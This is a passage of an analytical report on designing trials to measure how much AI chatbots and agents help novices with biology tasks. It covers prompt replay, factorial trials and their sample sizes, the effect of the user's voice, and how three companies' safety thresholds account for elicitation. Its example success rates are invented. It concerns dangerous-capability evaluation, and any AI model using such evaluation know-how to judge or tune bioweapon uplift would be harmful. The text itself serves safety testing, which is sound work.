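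If the rewritten prompts score 75%, voice accounts for 15 of the 30 points, and the other 15 come from what participants asked and left out. The split could change if researchers added the missing facts first, since a model might be less sensitive to voice when the prompt already includes those facts. Replaying prompts takes few enough resources that researchers can test all four combinations of novice or expert voice, with and without the missing facts.

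The tasks must be hard enough for a difference to show. A model that nearly always succeeds will score about the same whether the prompts are written in a novice's or an expert's voice. Ellison and colleagues found that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative, so researchers would do better to use the remaining difficult ones or prompts from people who got stuck in a real trial.

Replay can't follow a conversation past the first answer that changes. Suppose a participant asked why their cells were dying, the model suggested contamination, and the participant replied that the liquid looked clear. If the expert version of the question instead gets the answer that the cells are too crowded, the recorded reply about clear liquid no longer makes sense. The participant might also have done something different in the laboratory that day, which would have changed every later message.

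Researchers can replay later messages one at a time by giving the model the original conversation up to that point, with the user's messages rewritten. But the model's earlier answers were written for someone who sounded like a novice, and they may influence the new one. A language model could play the participant instead, but the simulated patients in the medical trial were a poor guide to real ones. Replay therefore mainly measures how the user's voice affects single answers. Over several weeks, small losses could add up, or people could recover most of them by asking again.

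### Changing the prompts or the people

A live trial can follow the whole conversation. Researchers could place a program between the participants and the model to rewrite each message. For a random half of the participants, it would put their messages into an expert's voice. For the other half, it would rephrase them without making them sound more expert, so that both groups had the same delays and the same risk of garbled meaning.

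Unlike replay, this design would capture any difficulty beginners have in using answers written for experts. It would probably overstate what a novice imitating an expert could achieve, because the program never lapses into writing like a novice. Some participants might also be confused by replies to words they hadn't written.

Longer training would test how much people can improve at prompting. One group could practise prompting for 40 hours on subjects such as planning a journey or repairing a bicycle, since practice on biology questions would also teach biology. Another group would spend the same time on a course that didn't involve AI. If the trained group then gained more from AI, the trial would show what a motivated person could learn in a few months, which lessons of 40 minutes or four hours can't. The reason for the gain would remain unclear, because trained people may supply more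 facts, ask better follow-up questions, check answers more carefully and sound more expert.

It would be quicker to recruit people who already use AI well but have never studied the field, such as programmers who work with models every day. They resemble the patient, capable, untrained people about whom a low novice result is least reassuring. But they may also be better than other novices at solving problems or reading technical documents. Researchers should randomly assign both the programmers and ordinary novices to AI or the internet alone, and compare the two groups' uplift rather than their success. Even then, the programmers might gain more because they are better at following good advice, not because they get more of it.

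To help test whether a novice had the necessary facts, researchers could give a specialist only the novice's notes and photographs and ask the specialist to write the prompt. If the model's answer is much better than the one the novice got, the novice had the facts but didn't know which ones mattered or what to ask. If it's no better, the notes probably lacked something important.

Specialists can't forget what they know, so someone has to check their prompts for facts that weren't in the notes. The novice, not the specialist, should then use the answer. Otherwise, the test would also measure the specialist's ability to spot mistakes.

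### A factorial trial and its size

A factorial trial varies two things at once and gives each combination to a different group. This one would vary AI access and the voice of participants' messages. Participants would use either a chatbot or a search engine, and a program would rewrite the messages of half the people using each tool to sound like an expert's. The task could be a harmless one done on a computer, such as working out why a batch of baker's yeast won't grow. The success rates below use the report's invented figures.

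| | Novice's voice | Expert voice |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 10% |
| Internet and AI | 28% | 32.5% |

The quantity to estimate is the interaction, which is the uplift in an expert voice minus the uplift in a novice's voice:

$$(32.5 - 10) - (28 - 10) = 4.5 \text{ points}$$

Assume that the groups are of equal size, that each person either passes or fails one task, and that nobody drops out. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of people needed in each group is then approximately

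$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \sum p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the effect to be detected, and the sum adds $p(1-p)$ for each group's success rate $p$.

An ordinary two-arm trial needs 71 people in each group to detect the 18-point uplift, or 142 in total, which is close to the size of the laboratory trial. The factorial trial needs about 2,330 in each of four groups to detect the interaction, or about 9,300 in total. The interaction is a quarter of the size of the uplift, which multiplies the number needed in each group by 16. Combining four uncertain success rates instead of two roughly doubles that number, and the trial has twice as many groups.

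Researchers could recruit fewer participants by not varying voice in the internet-only condition, since rewording a search is unlikely to matter much. They would then compare only the two groups with AI, which takes about 3,300 people. They could still measure the ordinary uplift with a small control group.

The numbers depend heavily on how much voice changes the model's accuracy. In the invented example, a 10-point gain in accuracy raises success by 3 points. The table applies Claude's 2.4-point and 25.5-point education gaps from the 2024 biography test to that example.

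| Gain in accuracy from an expert voice | Gain in task success | People needed, four groups | People needed, two AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 points | 0.7 points | 355,000 | 123,000 |
| 15 points | 4.5 points | 9,300 | 3,300 |
| 25.5 points | 7.7 points | 3,300 | 1,200 |

Short tasks make the trial more practical because each person can do several. If everyone has AI and does five tasks in each voice, and two results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, about 260 people would be enough to detect the 4.5-point difference. But participants may learn from the answers they get in one voice and use that knowledge on tasks in the other.

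Replay needs much less data. To detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75%, specialists would have to score about 150 answers in each voice, and fewer if each prompt appears in both. The effect is easier to detect at this stage because it is 15 points, compared with 4.5 after participants have acted on the answers. It makes sense to run a replay first, because if it finds hardly any difference, there is little reason to recruit thousands of people.

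Harmless tasks can show whether a model gives novices less accurate or less complete answers, but not whether it also withholds more from them when the subject is sensitive. A developer would have to test that separately and keep the prompts private.

### Trials that finish after the models have changed

Even an ordinary two-arm trial takes too long to run before most model releases. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it, and a trial can take eight weeks. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running, according to its co-author's post for METR.

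The co-author proposes a separate series of detailed trials, perhaps two a year at first, each covering several models. Companies would keep testing every model with benchmarks, and the trials would check whether the benchmarks still predicted what people could do. A trial could also run continuously, adding new participants as new models appear.

This works only if a company can respond to a bad result. It can strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. The proposal also assumes that a few months of higher risk would be tolerable.

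Researchers could reduce the delay by replaying recorded prompts on a new model as soon as it is ready. The prompts would slowly become less realistic, though, because people adapt their prompting to the models they have.

Money was less of an obstacle than the co-author thought people would assume. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. Staff were harder to find, especially people who could manage the operation. Four people worked on the trial full-time for over a year.

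Adding another model to the laboratory trial would be easy because the same participants could use it, but adding a group to test voice would require more participants. The trial cost about $12,400 per person, and at that rate a factorial trial with 9,300 people would cost about $115 million. The true figure would be lower because most of the costs were fixed, but it would still be far too much for a bench study, which is another reason to use short tasks on a computer.

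The post also recommends publishing methods in detail and recording forecasts before the results are known. Forecasts would be particularly useful for studies of user skill, because finding no difference is more informative if experts had predicted a large one. The post advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them. On that view, a company that gets a low novice result has more time to prepare and should keep preparing.

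### When the model needs less from the user

Some of these designs may matter less as models improve. A model that asks for missing facts makes up for a poor first prompt, which raises $q$, the chance of right advice in the report's formula. An agent, a model that carries out a task itself using software tools, removes some of the steps that a novice could get wrong, which raises $s$, the chance of success after right advice.

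The 2026 evidence for this is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models were more robust to low-quality prompts than those of mid-2025. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports how Terra, an agent that operates desktop software, did on OpenAI's internal benchmark of prompts that tend to cause errors. At its lowest reported reasoning setting, Terra made errors on 16.7% of the prompts, compared with 53.6% for its predecessor. At the highest setting, its error rate was 4.3%, 18 points lower than its predecessor's.

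This is a large improvement, and it would help people who don't know how to avoid such errors. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and a prompt that causes errors isn't necessarily one that a beginner would write. A user's choices also still matter, since in these results someone who leaves Terra on the low setting gets almost four times as many errors as someone who knows to change it.

Agents still fail often on difficult work. At its highest setting, Terra solved 50.3% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 21.5% for its predecessor. The user has to notice when it fails. OpenAI says Terra is more likely than its predecessor to disclose its limitations and report when it is stuck. This should help beginners most, because they are least able to find a mistake on their own.

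In laboratory work, the model still depends on the user to observe and carry out the experiment. It can ask what the cells look like, but a beginner may describe them badly. The beginner's reply also gives the model another sample of their writing, so asking for context wouldn't remove answer degradation. If models get the missing facts but still respond to voice, voice would account for a larger share of any remaining gap.

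Overall, user skill will probably come to matter less, though more slowly for lab work than for tasks on a computer. A trial of novices using older chatbots would then be a poor guide to how well the same people would do with agents, even if their prompting had not improved.

### Whose uplift counts

AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and those for biology mostly depend on whom a model could help. The main policies are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. The table compares the thresholds most relevant to novices.

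| Company | User | Comparison | Allowance for better elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Tests aim for the most that threat actors could get from the model |
| Anthropic | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated | No fixed margin in the policy's main sections |
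| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Tests add tools and computing power, with a safety buffer of no stated size |

These definitions describe a user's training or resources, but not how they write or how well they use AI, both of which can change the uplift a trial measures.

#### OpenAI

The users in OpenAI's "High" biological threshold are called novices but have some relevant training. A trial of complete beginners could therefore find less uplift than those users would get. The threshold also measures uplift against a 2021 baseline, so the right control group is one without modern chatbots. A study that compares a new model with an older one could find little difference even if both are well above the threshold.

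Of the three policies, OpenAI's deals most directly with the elicitation gap. Its testers are supposed to use the model's strongest settings, a version that rarely refuses for safety reasons, and the best available supporting software. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the model. It doesn't estimate the size of that possible improvement as a number that researchers could add to a trial's result.

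Laboratory studies are among the "deep dives" that OpenAI may use to check its automated tests. If novices gain little from a model in such a study, that result can therefore support a judgement that the model is below the High threshold. It shouldn't be the only basis for that judgement, because ordinary participants don't represent the most skilled threat actors. The evidence would be stronger if people with long training in prompting also gained little.

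A low novice result is almost no evidence about whether a model meets OpenAI's higher, "Critical" thresholds. In biology, a model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with tools and no human help. The cybersecurity threshold likewise concerns attacks a model can carry out without a person, or when given only a high-level goal. GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model at that level in September 2026, and OpenAI says Terra meets it too.

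These thresholds may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach, but in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. In late October, Help Net Security was still describing the April 2025 thresholds.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold for known weapons applies to individuals or groups with a basic technical background. Participants in the laboratory trial worked alone, so their low success rate doesn't show what a group could do if one member was good at prompting and another at hands-on lab work.

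Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. To reach it, a model would have to replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise need to recruit. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Novices' results, whether high or low, cannot show whether a model has reached this threshold.

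Anthropic doesn't specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It publishes its evidence and reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. A low novice result could be part of the case that a model gives little help to people with basic training. But Anthropic also plans to maintain or strengthen its current protections against known weapons, so a low result wouldn't justify weakening them under this policy.

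An earlier version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold margin, called a "scaling buffer". In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish this margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

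#### Google

Google defines its users by resources rather than training. A biologist with little money and a beginner with enough money to hire help both fit the definition. A trial that recruits only novices therefore covers just some of the relevant people and could miss those who would gain most.

The threshold is also defined by harm rather than success at a task. A model reaches it if it helps these actors enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026, Google added a lower level for attacks that would cause significant but less than severe harm. To judge from a trial's result whether a model reaches either level, researchers also need to estimate how many people would try, how many steps they would have to complete and how much damage they could do.

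Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model is approaching the main threshold. The safety buffer between them mostly allows for progress between tests. However, in a note on AI research, Google says tests should be conservative because other groups may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities. A low novice result could help show that a model is still far from the main threshold, but how much to allow for more skilled users would be a matter of judgement.

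#### Calculating a margin

Replay and model-alone scores could provide a more explicit margin. In the invented example, novices get right advice 60% of the time and gain 18 points from AI. If the model is right 90% of the time on the full expert-written question, perfect asking would raise $q$ by 0.30. Each right answer is worth 0.30 more than a wrong one, so the margin is

$$0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.09$$

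or 9 points, for a total uplift of 27. This covers voice, missing facts and badly chosen questions together, but assumes that people would use the better answers no more or less skilfully. It doesn't cover an actor with more field knowledge, or software that improves on the model's own score.

The uncertainty from the trial's size can be larger than this margin. With 142 participants, the 95% confidence interval around the 18 points runs from about 5 to 31. A company that wants to rely on a low novice result should therefore add the margin for better prompting to the top of the interval, then compare the total with its threshold.
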